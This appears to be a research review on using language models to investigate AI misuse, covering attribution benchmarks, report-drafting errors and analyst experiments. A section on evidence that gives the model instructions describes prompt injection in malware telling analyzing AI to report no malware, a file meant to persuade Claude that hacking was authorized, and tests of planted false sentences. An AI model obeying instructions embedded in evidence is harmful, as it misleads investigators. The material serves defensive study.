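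An investigator might make the same mistake by prompting a model to "show that this account is state-sponsored". Suppose the account was active on 40 days, 31 of them weekdays. The investigator could get the accurate answer that 78 percent of the active days were weekdays, which seems to suggest an office job. But weekdays make up 71 percent of all days, so a hobbyist who ignored the calendar would average about 29 weekdays out of 40. If the investigator had asked for evidence against state sponsorship, the answer could have cited the nine days of weekend activity and been equally accurate.

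A better prompt would ask how probable this pattern is for each of a government employee, a contractor and a hobbyist. The model then has to make the comparison that both one-sided answers left out. Allen and Peterson did not test attribution, so their results don't show how large the effect would be there. It could well be larger than in the tasks they tested, because attribution has no standard method, which leaves a model more choices about what to count.

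### Reading the traces of an attack

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on work closer to a misuse investigation. The models had to answer 229 questions about what the attackers had done in 25 hacking incidents, which came from platforms that train security analysts. They could run forensic tools on evidence such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory.

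| Model | Average share of questions correct per incident | Incidents with every answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 3 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0 of 25 |

The incidents had about nine questions each, so a model that is right 82 percent of the time will usually get at least one wrong. If the errors were independent, it would get all nine right in 0.82⁹ = 17 percent of incidents, or about 4 of 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better because its errors were concentrated in certain incidents. This happened partly because later answers often depended on earlier ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not answer the questions about its contents. A person with limited time should therefore check the model's first steps before its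 conclusions.

The models also did worse when the attacker had tried to hide something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered every question about scanning, which leaves an obvious pattern in network traffic, but only 74 percent of the questions about how attackers had avoided detection.

Jajodia and colleagues tested four models on 135 security alerts, 80 of which were false alarms. GPT-5 recognized all 80 false alarms and missed 3 of the 55 real attacks, while GPT-4o mini mistook 34 of the false alarms for attacks. GPT-5's result is impressive, but 80 false alarms are too few to show that a model is ready to sort alerts for a large company. A model that makes no errors on 80 false alarms could still mistake almost 4 percent of them for attacks in the long run, and even a 1 percent error rate made most flags false in the earlier example of a million accounts. A team would need to test a model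 on about 300 false alarms without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 percent.

A single run can also mislead. Jajodia and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet work through the incidents three times, with settings meant to keep the output the same. The scores still varied, especially GPT-4o's on the harder tasks. The models did not always use the same commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer.

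The wording of the questions also mattered. The original training questions often assumed facts that an analyst would first have to establish, so the researchers rewrote them. One asked which network address was responsible for a port scan, in which an attacker probes a computer for ways in. GPT-4o mini looked at traffic volume and named the scan's target. When the question first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan, the model compared the connections to each port and named the right address.

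Removing an assumption can also make a task harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the web address of a PHP file (a common type of web page) when the question mentioned PHP. When the question asked only whether the attacker had visited an address that pointed to a file, the model searched for other file types and missed the PHP address. These are single examples, so either result could be due to chance, but they suggest that an investigator should leave out hints about the conclusion and keep hints about where to look.

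None of these questions were about who was behind an attack. All the incidents also involved real attacks, so a model that assumed an attack had happened would rarely have been wrong.

### Naming the attacker

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on tasks that included attribution. One task was to detect false flags, which are clues that attackers plant to make someone else look responsible. The table shows scores for three well-known models, where 1 is perfect.

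| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link an incident to a known actor | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Attribute a campaign | Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Detect false flags | F1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Weigh evidence | BLEU | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

F1 combines the share of false flags a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that catches 68 percent of false flags and is right in 68 percent of its warnings scores 0.68. GPT-5 had the best score of the 15 models, and the seven cybersecurity models scored between 0.29 and 0.58. An investigator therefore can't rely on these models to notice planted evidence.

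The last row is little evidence of how well a model reasons, although it looks the most relevant to weighing hypotheses. BLEU measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, so a wrong assessment that repeats the expected phrases can outscore a sound one in different words.

Meng and colleagues also sorted the models' failures into 15 types. Among general-purpose models, the most common was confusion when reports about an attack contradicted one another. Models also gave too much weight to traces that different attackers share. In one example, a model linked suspicious traffic on a financial network to the malware QakBot because the indicators of compromise looked similar, but the traffic came from another malware family, IcedID.

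Some systems look up past cases before naming a suspect. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes one that searches 2,199 published threat reports for passages similar to the clues in a new case. A language model then names the most likely group and explains its choice. Rani and Shukla tested the system on 30 other reports, using GPT-4o to extract clues such as the malware, the targets and the dates. GPT-4o also did best of the four models at naming suspects, identifying the right group in 19 of the 30 cases (63 percent) and the right country in 26 (87 percent).

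Rani and Shukla used a scoring rule called pass@3, which counts a case as solved if any of three attempts gives the right answer. This is generous, because an investigator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to believe. If the attempts were independent, a model that was right only 28 percent of the time would pass 63 percent of cases, since 1 − 0.72³ is about 0.63. Repeated attempts by one model tend to agree, so its accuracy on a single attempt was probably higher than 28 percent.

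The system scored higher on countries than on groups partly because it confused groups from the same country. It ranked APT29 above the correct answer, APT28, when both are Russian, and made a similar mistake with two North Korean groups. Countries may also be easier to guess because a few of them account for many of the known groups. A fair baseline would be to name the most common country every time.

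### Recall or reasoning?

Rani and Shukla tried to prevent their models from answering from memory. The 30 test reports came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. But the groups were already well documented. In one case, the clues included the malware Crimson RAT and fake Indian government addresses, which earlier reports had tied to the Pakistan-linked group APT36. The system named APT36, but anyone who had read those earlier reports could have done the same.

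Matching a case to past reports is useful, and human analysts do it too, but it requires little weighing of evidence. It works best when the attacker is a known group that behaves as usual. An impostor who copied APT36's malware and addresses would leave the same clues. The system also chooses from a set of known groups, so it cannot correctly identify a new attacker. This matters more for AI misuse now that small, unknown actors can run campaigns that once suggested a state was responsible.

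Published reports are also an imperfect source of correct answers. A security company's attribution may be wrong, and a model that agrees with it will then be scored as correct. If the model can also search the company's earlier reports, their agreement with the attribution is another case of one source looking like several.

An investigator can test whether a model is relying on recall by replacing distinctive names with neutral labels. Jajodia and colleagues similarly removed company names and gave the evidence files generic names to make models less likely to remember published solutions. In an attribution case, "Crimson RAT" could become "remote-access tool 1", with a description of what it does. If the model then stops naming APT36, its first answer depended mostly on the tool's name. That answer may still be right, but the investigator should count it as one clue about a tool rather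 than a judgment about the whole case.

### How far the results apply to current models

All five studies used models that are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

| Study | Most recent models tested | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Quality of hypotheses |
| Allen and Peterson, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | Accuracy and stability of estimates |
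| Jajodia and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Answers about attacks and alerts |
| Meng and colleagues, September 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 | Threat-intelligence tasks, including attribution |
| Rani and Shukla, June 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Names of groups and countries |

Current models would probably solve many more of the hacking incidents, since each generation in that test did much better than the one before. Their response to a prompt that hints at the desired answer is harder to predict. Newer models in the hospital experiment were more susceptible to such hints, though companies could train models to resist them. A team that switches to a better model should therefore test for this problem again.

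### Running the same case in both directions

The evidence supports three habits, although none of these studies tested all three together. The first is to ask neutral questions. The prompt, the file names and any earlier draft in the same conversation should not reveal which explanation the team favors.

The second is to settle the list of hypotheses before anyone scores the evidence. Otherwise, the model could drop an inconvenient explanation halfway through, or add one that fits only the latest clue. A person can collect every explanation the model has proposed, add others from past cases and write down the final list. The model then estimates how probable each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis. If someone thinks of a new explanation later, the model should make the same estimates for it using all the evidence, including items the team has already discussed.

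Finally, the team can run the same case several times under opposite prompts, each time in a new conversation. Allen and Peterson recommend comparing neutral, confirming and disconfirming versions of a question. Here are invented results for the probability that a government sponsors an account:

| Prompt | Five answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probability that the account is state-sponsored | 50, 60, 55, 45, 60% | 54% |
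| Show that the account is state-sponsored | 75, 80, 70, 85, 80% | 78% |
| Show that the account is not state-sponsored | 30, 40, 35, 25, 35% | 33% |

The neutral answers differ by up to 15 points, so a gap of that size between two prompts might mean little. But the averages under the two opposite prompts are 45 points apart, and only the wording changed. The team should not report 54 percent as if it came from the evidence. Averaging all 15 answers would not help, because the two biases may not be equally strong and so may not cancel out.

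A small gap between a model's answers to two differently worded prompts would suggest that the wording had little effect, but the answer could still be wrong. A model that has learned to associate a certain tool with one country may blame that country under every prompt. When the gap is large, the investigator can list the evidence that the model cited under one prompt but not the other, then check those items in the original logs.

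## What goes wrong when a language model drafts the report?

Investigators can judge a case well and still publish an inaccurate report. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report caused alarm and the military began planning to act on it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

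Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes the CNN story by Lillis and Cohen, describes how the false report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake on a closer look.

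CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also repeats CNN's reporting, so it adds no independent confirmation. If the story is right, the second use of AI made the first mistake harder to notice, because military officials tend to trust documents in that format. An investigator at an AI company could run into the same problem by asking a model to interpret a log and then turn its answer into a threat report.

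### What a draft leaves out

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of professional threat analysts, who read public articles about attacks, look for further sources and write reports for customers. Some of the models' text was accurate but too thin to be useful. One draft described the hacking group WIRTE only by its links to Hamas and another group. The experts also wanted to know how long WIRTE had been active, whom it attacked and how it got into victims' networks.

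Omissions are hard to notice because every sentence in the draft may be true. A model might describe how a suspect stole customer records but leave out the suspect's message offering to sell them. A reader would then miss the best evidence of a criminal motive.

A different problem with longer drafts is that they can include details missing from the reference text. Chen and colleagues give two summaries of an attack by Water Gamayun, a Russian group, and report that analysts preferred the more detailed one. The detailed summary says the group has been active since at least April 2024, but the text used as its reference does not include this date. The date may have come from another article or from the model's training data, and a reader can't tell which.

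### Wrong labels on real details

In one draft, a model listed a string of characters as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The string was actually a commit ID, which identifies a saved change to code. The two can look exactly alike, so a reader can't catch the mistake without checking the source. A defender who searched a network for the string would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the attackers had never been there.

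Another error involved MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog that gives each attack technique a code. The model labeled a technique for bypassing a Windows security prompt as T1556.004, which is the code for tampering with logins on network devices. The code and the bypass technique both exist, so an editor who looked them up separately would find nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues measured how often such details were correct, using 1,310 indicators of compromise and 1,565 technique labels that experts had identified. They tested four models, two of which had extra training on security data.

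| | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, extra training | GPT-4o mini, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's indicators that were correct | 82% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
| Share of the model's technique labels that were correct | 28% | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| Share of the experts' technique labels that the model found | 23% | 18% | 18% | 14% |

Even at the better accuracy rates, many reports will contain an error. If each indicator has an 85 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten indicators in a report are correct is only 20 percent (0.85¹⁰). Technique labels are harder to get right because the model has to interpret behavior instead of copying a string. Experts can also disagree about them, so some of the "wrong" labels may be defensible.

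The models were better at explaining how an attack worked than who was behind it. Chen and colleagues adjusted a judge model until it agreed with experts more than 95 percent of the time, then used it to score the text from 1 to 5. For accuracy, o3-mini scored 4.6 on the causes of attacks and 3.7 on the attackers. Its descriptions of attackers scored 4.8 for clarity but only 3.0 for linking information to its source, so a reader who judges such a draft by how well it reads will trust it too much.

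### Real details from the wrong attack

GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and newer ones might invent less. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a stronger one, GPT-6.1-Sol. The models were asked to read 315 full-length threat reports and list the hacking groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved in each attack.

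The models found most of the right answers but also listed many items that were not in the answer key. On the test reports, the two cheap models found 81 to 98 percent of the items in the key, but only 6 to 34 percent of the items they listed matched it. GPT-6.1-Sol was no better on vulnerabilities, where about 6 percent of its items matched.

Those low percentages don't mean that the models made up the rest. The answer key included only the main items for each attack, so a model could lose points for listing a minor one. Qian had two other language models classify a sample of the results, with a third settling their disagreements, and used the sample to estimate what the errors consisted of:

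- About 66 percent were background, such as a vulnerability that the report mentions in its history of the group but that played no part in this attack.
- About 20 percent were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key.
- About 1 percent had no support in the report at all.

The last figure is a lower bound and no human checked the labels, but the pattern is clear enough to change what a reviewer should look for. Almost every wrong vulnerability identifier (at least 99.7 percent) appeared in the source report, so a reviewer who searches the source for the identifier will find it and may approve the error. The reviewer should check whether, according to the source, the attackers used that vulnerability in this attack.

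The same mistake is easy to make in misuse cases. If a suspect pastes a news article about an old hacking campaign into a chat, a model summarizing the log could list the vulnerabilities from the article as the suspect's own methods.

### Guesses that become facts

A draft may report a possibility correctly in one place and treat it as a fact in another. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, about attacks on Ivanti's network software, the draft says that a second flaw "might be exploited" together with the first. But it also includes a technique in its list of what the attackers did, citing only the second flaw as the reason.

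The reason given for a claim may also fail to support it. In a draft about hijacked MikroTik routers, the model listed the use of valid accounts as a technique, with high confidence, because the attackers had used "stolen credentials". But the draft's account of the attack mentions no theft. According to that account, many of the routers came with an administrator account and a blank password. The label may still be right, since default accounts count as valid accounts in the ATT&CK catalog. But a company that read about stolen credentials might reset everyone's password and leave the blank one in place. The same draft lists phishing links as a technique, but the emails it describes carried a zip file.

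Qian also measured how often a passage contained the evidence that a model claimed to have found there. On the strictest test, the evidence was there for 24 percent of GLM-5.3-Flash's items, 37 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 40 percent of GPT-6.1-Sol's. Much of the mismatch was only in wording. For example, a model wrote the catalog term "Spearphishing Link" where the report described a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment. But a person checking such a claim against the passage still has to decide whether the two descriptions mean the same thing.

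### Lost dissent and dropped hedges

Suppose two of three investigators think the government of Country A runs a group of accounts, while the third suspects a private firm. If they ask a model for one clear paragraph, it may write that "investigators assess" that the government is responsible. That wording is defensible, but the reader can't tell that anyone disagreed. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Qian measured how often models leave out dissenting views, so a team should include the minority view in the evidence it gives the model and check that it appears in the draft.

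Hedges can get lost each time someone shortens a text. A finding might go from a log to a summary, then to case notes, a draft report and an executive summary. If each of these four steps keeps a "possibly" 90 percent of the time, the word survives all four 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so small omissions can remove about a third of the hedges. Using fixed terms for likelihood makes the loss easier to detect, since the same term should appear in every version.

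### Confidence scores can't settle the matter

A team can't safely save time by checking only the details the model says it is unsure about. Qian's models stated average confidence of 80 to more than 90 percent, but only 5 to 32 percent of their items matched the answer key. Even allowing for the strict key, the stated confidence levels are almost useless as probabilities.

Running the model several times worked better. Qian had each cheap model repeat the task five times and ranked its items by how often they came up. The 30 percent of items that came up most often were correct 12 to 23 percentage points more often than the rest. A reviewer who checked the top fifth of the ranked vulnerabilities would have seen 96 percent of the correct ones.

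However, items at the top of the ranking could still be wrong. For hacking groups, 11 of the first 13 were wrong, perhaps because a model that mistakes a famous group mentioned as background for the attacker will do so on every run. Thresholds that worked for one set of reports also failed on a newer set. A team can use repeated runs to decide what to check first, but shouldn't publish an attribution just because the model gave it five times.

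### Evidence that gives the model instructions

A language model receives both the investigator's instructions and the evidence as text, and it can mistake evidence for instructions. If a document contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may follow it as if the investigator had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Malware authors have already tried to exploit this. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing a message that told any AI model analyzing it to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The attempt failed on the models Check Point tried.

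AI misuse cases are unusually prone to this problem because much of the evidence consists of instructions to a language model. The extortionist GTG-2002, for example, kept a file written to persuade Claude that the hacking was authorized. If an investigator gives that file to another model, the model might repeat the false claim of authorization in its summary, even if it follows none of the instructions.

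A planted falsehood can mislead a model even when no instruction accompanies it. Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 cases and retested the two cheap models.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Says the attackers used a fake vulnerability | Accepted it in 96% of cases | Accepted it in 100% |
| Blames an organization that was not involved | Accepted it in 73% | Accepted it in 96% |
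| Withdraws the claim about the real vulnerability | Dropped the real one in 34% | Dropped the real one in 76% |
| Mentions a fake vulnerability but says it is unrelated | Linked it to the attack in 27% | Linked it to the attack in 5% |

The first three results are partly what we would want from a tool that reports what a document says. The model had no other source to check the sentence against, and a human reader might have believed it too. The last result is harder to excuse, because the sentence itself said the vulnerability was irrelevant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stated about as much confidence in the false vulnerabilities as in the real ones. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol, and stronger models may be misled less often.

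Separating instructions from evidence more clearly may help, but a team should also limit what a misled model can do. A model can read a suspect's files without being able to close a case, send a report or delete evidence. Someone still has to check the model's important statements against evidence that the suspect could not have written.

### Why use a model at all?

The strongest reason to have a model draft reports is speed. The analysts Chen and colleagues surveyed typically needed several hours to analyze one incident. GPT-4o took about 12 minutes to sort the benchmark's articles by relevance from short descriptions, and it missed only about 1 percent of the relevant ones. But only 36 percent of the articles it accepted were relevant, so it left the analysts a lot to read. For a company with thousands of alerts, a flawed first draft may be better than no report.

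A model can also cover more sources than a person has time for. The draft about the MikroTik routers mentioned the blank password, which the human expert had missed despite reading several articles. Models can preserve uncertainty too. Another expert was impressed that the draft about Ivanti said the security company Mandiant "suspects" groups linked to China were responsible, although the same draft mishandled the second flaw.

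Consistency is a more modest benefit. A model can put the indicators, techniques and recommendations in the same place in every report, which one analyst said saved switching between tools. It can also check every draft for missing confidence levels and vague phrases, a dull job that people tend to skip. But a consistent format can make a false report look as reliable as a true one, as the story of the Chinese ship suggests.

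The sorting test used GPT-4o on its own. The examples of coverage and consistency came from a system that included expert feedback and a database check, and the praise came from analysts at the organization that built it. Chen and colleagues did not compare finished reports by people working with and without the system.

### How intelligence services are responding

In a speech on April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said that AI tools would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do the thinking for analysts.

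The public knows very little about that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved, which goes further than Defense One. Its headline calls the report the first of its kind, but the article says only that it "may be". Neither article describes the report's subject, how anyone checked it or whether it was right. The report is evidence that the CIA is willing to use AI this way, but not that the method works.

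Some officials consider delay the greater danger. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, argues that the agencies could become obsolete if they don't change how they work. Both concerns are reasonable, but agencies can correct course only if they find the errors. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials found the error shortly before a boarding.

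ODNI's analytic standards have no explicit rule on disclosing AI use, but they require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. If a chatbot identified a ship's cargo, an analyst probably couldn't meet that requirement without mentioning the chatbot. The update McMahon proposes could clarify whether analysts must disclose AI use.

Readers need to know which judgments depend on a model's reading of the evidence and who checked them. A general notice that "AI assisted with this report" would not help much, since it could refer to anything from correcting the spelling to identifying who was responsible for the misuse. The team should also keep the prompts and the model's original output, so it can later find out whether an error came from the source, the model or an editor. AI companies that publish threat reports could do this without waiting for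 a government rule.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

**A source link for every claim** makes checking faster, and Chen and colleagues' system includes such links. But Qian's results suggest that a link will often lead to a passage that mentions the right vulnerability in connection with the wrong attack. Each link should therefore come with the exact words that support the claim. If the investigator can't find such words, the report should say that the claim is an inference.

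**Checking technical details against a database** helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues' system compares indicators with VirusTotal, a service that collects scans of suspicious files and addresses. The full system raised the share of correct indicators by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and raised o3-mini's share of correct technique labels from 35 to 42 percent. It also took about four times as long to extract indicators with GPT-4o.

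The paper's text gives the gain for indicators as 26 points, but its detailed results show a gain of 2.6 points for GPT-4o, so the decimal may be misplaced. The text also describes o3-mini's technique labels as improving from 28 percent, which was GPT-4o's score. The system is supposed to catch errors of this kind, and anyone who cited the text without checking the results would repeat them.

A database can't prove an indicator right or wrong either. In the draft about Ivanti, three of the four file fingerprints were not in VirusTotal. They may have been mistakes, or the malware may have been too new or rare for anyone to have uploaded it, so a failed lookup is a reason to return to the source. A successful lookup confirms only that the indicator exists, and a fingerprint could still belong to malware from a different attack.

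**A separate evidence file** addresses errors that links and databases miss. Before asking the model for a draft, the investigator records each piece of evidence with its exact wording, its original source and any checks made on it. The model can use the file but not change it. In McMahon's surveillance example, the file would still contain the three observations after the model had condensed them. The argument for this safeguard is good, but none of the experiments above tested whether it reduces errors.

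*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) implements the idea in a program that uses a model to extract arguments from documents and divides them into claims, evidence, the assumptions that connect the two, qualifications and objections. This extracted record stays fixed. Analysts build their own argument in a separate workspace, where the model can suggest changes but only a person can accept them.

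Suppose an analyst claims that an operator works for a ministry because the operator addressed briefings to it. GroundWork would show the assumption that people who address briefings to a ministry work for it. If no document states this, the program marks the assumption as inferred. The analyst can then attach the objection that a private firm looking for a customer might also address briefings to a ministry.

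The program can also show how much a conclusion depends on one source. In an invented legal example, the user sets aside an inspector general's report and half of the supporting evidence disappears. In a medical example, 16 items support a claim about patients and 4 oppose it. Only counting the items would be misleading, because 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice.

In an intelligence example, an analyst compares two claims about whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence fits both claims. An ordinary summary might have obscured this by listing the evidence for a shortage next to the possible remedies.

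The evidence for GroundWork is still thin. Vink and colleagues wrote the examples themselves and walked four professionals through the program for about an hour each. None of the four worked in intelligence, and nobody measured whether the program made conclusions more accurate. The researchers also warn that an explicit argument can still be wrong. The model that extracts the evidence can misread a document, and a neat diagram may then make the error look well supported.

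### One paragraph, checked claim by claim

The following draft is invented, but each of its errors resembles one described above.

> A group working for the government of Country A used 40 accounts to attack a logistics company in May. The hackers exploited vulnerability X, installed a malicious file with the fingerprint 3f9c… and stole 2,000 customer records.

An investigator splits the paragraph into claims and compares each with the original evidence:

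| Claim | What the evidence contains | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| One group used 40 accounts | Payment records link 31 accounts; the other 9 sent similar prompts | Separate the two sets |
| The group works for the government of Country A | An outside company "suspects" this; one of the team's three investigators thinks a private firm is more likely | Give the team's own probability and the dissent |
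| The hackers exploited vulnerability X | The cited article mentions it only in connection with an attack in 2023 | Delete |
| They installed a file with the fingerprint 3f9c… | The string is the commit ID of a public hacking tool that the operator downloaded | Relabel |
| They stole 2,000 customer records | The operator's AI model wrote that it had copied them; the company has not confirmed this | Name the source of the claim |

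This check can't find anything that the draft left out, so the investigator also goes through the evidence file and asks where each important item appears in the draft. One is missing. The operator had offered to sell the records to a stranger, which counts against government work. The team had already considered this message when it estimated a 60 percent chance of government involvement. The corrected paragraph reads:

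> Payment records link 31 accounts that took part in an attack on a logistics company in May. Another 9 accounts sent similar prompts but may belong to someone else. We think there is about a 60 percent chance that the operator of the 31 accounts works for the government of Country A. Our confidence is low because the estimate rests mainly on another company's suspicion, and because the operator offered to sell customer records to a stranger. One of our three investigators thinks a private firm is more likely. The operator downloaded a public hacking tool (commit 3f9c…). The operator's AI model wrote that it had copied 2,000 customer records, but the company has not confirmed any theft.

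The new version is about three times as long and less exciting, so someone will probably want to shorten it for an executive summary or a press release. A model can do that too, but the investigator then has to check the short version against the evidence file, not just against the long version, which may still contain errors that the first check missed.

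## Do analysts judge better with a language model's help?

An investigator who checks a model's draft may correct its mistakes or adopt them. In most experiments, people gave better answers with a model's help, especially when they had to find facts quickly. They were much worse at noticing when the model was wrong, so requiring a human to approve the result protects less than it seems to.

### Thirty minutes and fifty articles

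Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues ran the experiment closest to intelligence work, described in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025). They gave 30 soldiers from a German master's program in intelligence studies 50 news articles that mentioned Syria and poison gas. The soldiers had to brief a commander on the sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people in April 2017. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit a rebel gas store. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful.

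The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions and 5 more to judge how likely various statements were. About half, chosen at random, used an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarized articles and labeled names and places. The rest used a keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit. They took almost four hours on average, and their responses served as the answer key.

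The 14 people with AI scored over 6.5 points more than the 15 without it (a technical problem excluded one person). The 21 questions were worth one to three points each, so the gap was between 10 and 31 percent of the maximum score. The AI group's probabilities were also closer to the experts' overall. For example, the experts thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin or chlorine. The AI group mostly agreed, while the control group's average answer was only "unlikely".

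The tool clearly helped with questions that had short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. On questions that required an argument, the difference was not statistically significant, though a group of 29 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The tool also failed both trick questions. One was about which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed. None had, but the tool always returned a passage that seemed to answer the question. An investigator who asks such a tool which government directed an account might likewise get a name even if no government did.

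One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, but the article declares no conflict of interest. The scores also measure agreement with experts, who could be wrong about a disputed attack.

### More sources, worse forecasts

Financial analysts provide a larger test with more certain answers, because companies later publish the earnings the analysts tried to predict. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform, at no extra cost to subscribers. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) treated the launch as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not another without a researcher arranging it.

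The study compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the tool's launch, and subtracted the second group's change from the first's. For example, FactSet reports went from about 19 sources to 24 while the others stayed roughly flat, which suggests the tool added about five. After adjusting for differences between analysts, companies and dates, the estimated increases were 26 percent for sources, 24 percent for topics and 21 percent for methods of analysis.

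The forecasts in these reports became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. The measure of accuracy was:

accuracy = (median error of analysts covering the company − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of their errors

Forecast accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations. If analysts' forecast errors for a company had a standard deviation of 4 cents per share, this would mean an extra error of about 0.6 cents. In December 2025, Xue and colleagues reported a 59 percent rise in forecast errors, but their September 2026 revision relies on this smaller effect.

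The loss occurred mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. It was weak or absent among less busy analysts. The reports also contained more conflicting signals about earnings. When the researchers gave the same information to a statistical model, its forecasts did not get worse. They therefore think the tool supplied good information faster than busy people could check and combine it.

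This explanation is plausible but not proven. Xue and colleagues could see who cited FactSet but not who used Mercury, and the group citing FactSet changed as its share of reports doubled over the period. Their statistical model may also have benefited from later data that the analysts did not have. In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu found the opposite, that analysts at brokerages with more AI made more accurate forecasts, partly because AI reduced the effects of fatigue. Xue and colleagues suggest that general chatbots take over routine work and free up attention, whereas Mercury gives analysts more to read.

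That distinction also fits the German experiment, in which the AI tool reduced the amount of reading. An investigator might benefit from a model that finds the one relevant payment in a long log, but might do worse with one that adds twenty loosely related accounts to every case.

### An assistant built to be overconfident

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. One group could consult a model set up to give high-quality forecasting advice. Another could consult a model that the researchers had made overconfident and told to neglect base rates. Both groups were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group.

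The overconfident assistant's success depended partly on one unusual question. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that overconfidence reduced the benefit by more than a quarter. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions, so the experiment didn't compare either assistant with using no AI.

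It is not clear why the overconfident assistant helped. Perhaps it still brought up relevant facts, and people discounted its certainty. An investigator may find it harder to discount an assistant's certainty about an attribution, because later events rarely show whether the attribution was right.

### A model can reduce some biases and increase others

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which studies how people make decisions, tested whether a language model could counter common biases in 3,793 British and American adults. BIT compared people who had no model with people who had to send a model at least one message before answering.

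In one question, about sunk costs, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting when a library offered a better one for free. Without the model, people who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel than people who had paid $30. With the model, the gap was 16 points. In another question, a driver had an unlucky delay on the more reliable of two routes. The delay raised the share of people choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points without the model and by 10 with it.

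These two biases can also affect investigations. A team that has spent weeks on one suspect may be reluctant to drop the theory, and a team that missed one dangerous user may overreact to the next alert.

BIT also found that when people used the model, a random number had much less influence on their estimates of daily births in the United States. But they could get the number of births from the model, so this may not show that their judgment improved.

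On a fourth question, the model made a bias worse. The question included an overpriced magazine subscription as a decoy to make another one look attractive. The model correctly explained the trick, then recommended the subscription the decoy was meant to promote. People can evidently follow a recommendation even when it conflicts with the explanation given with it.

The groups may also have differed by the end. Only 70 percent of the people who had to use the model finished, compared with 94 percent of those without it. Those who finished with the model may have been more patient.

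### When the advice is wrong

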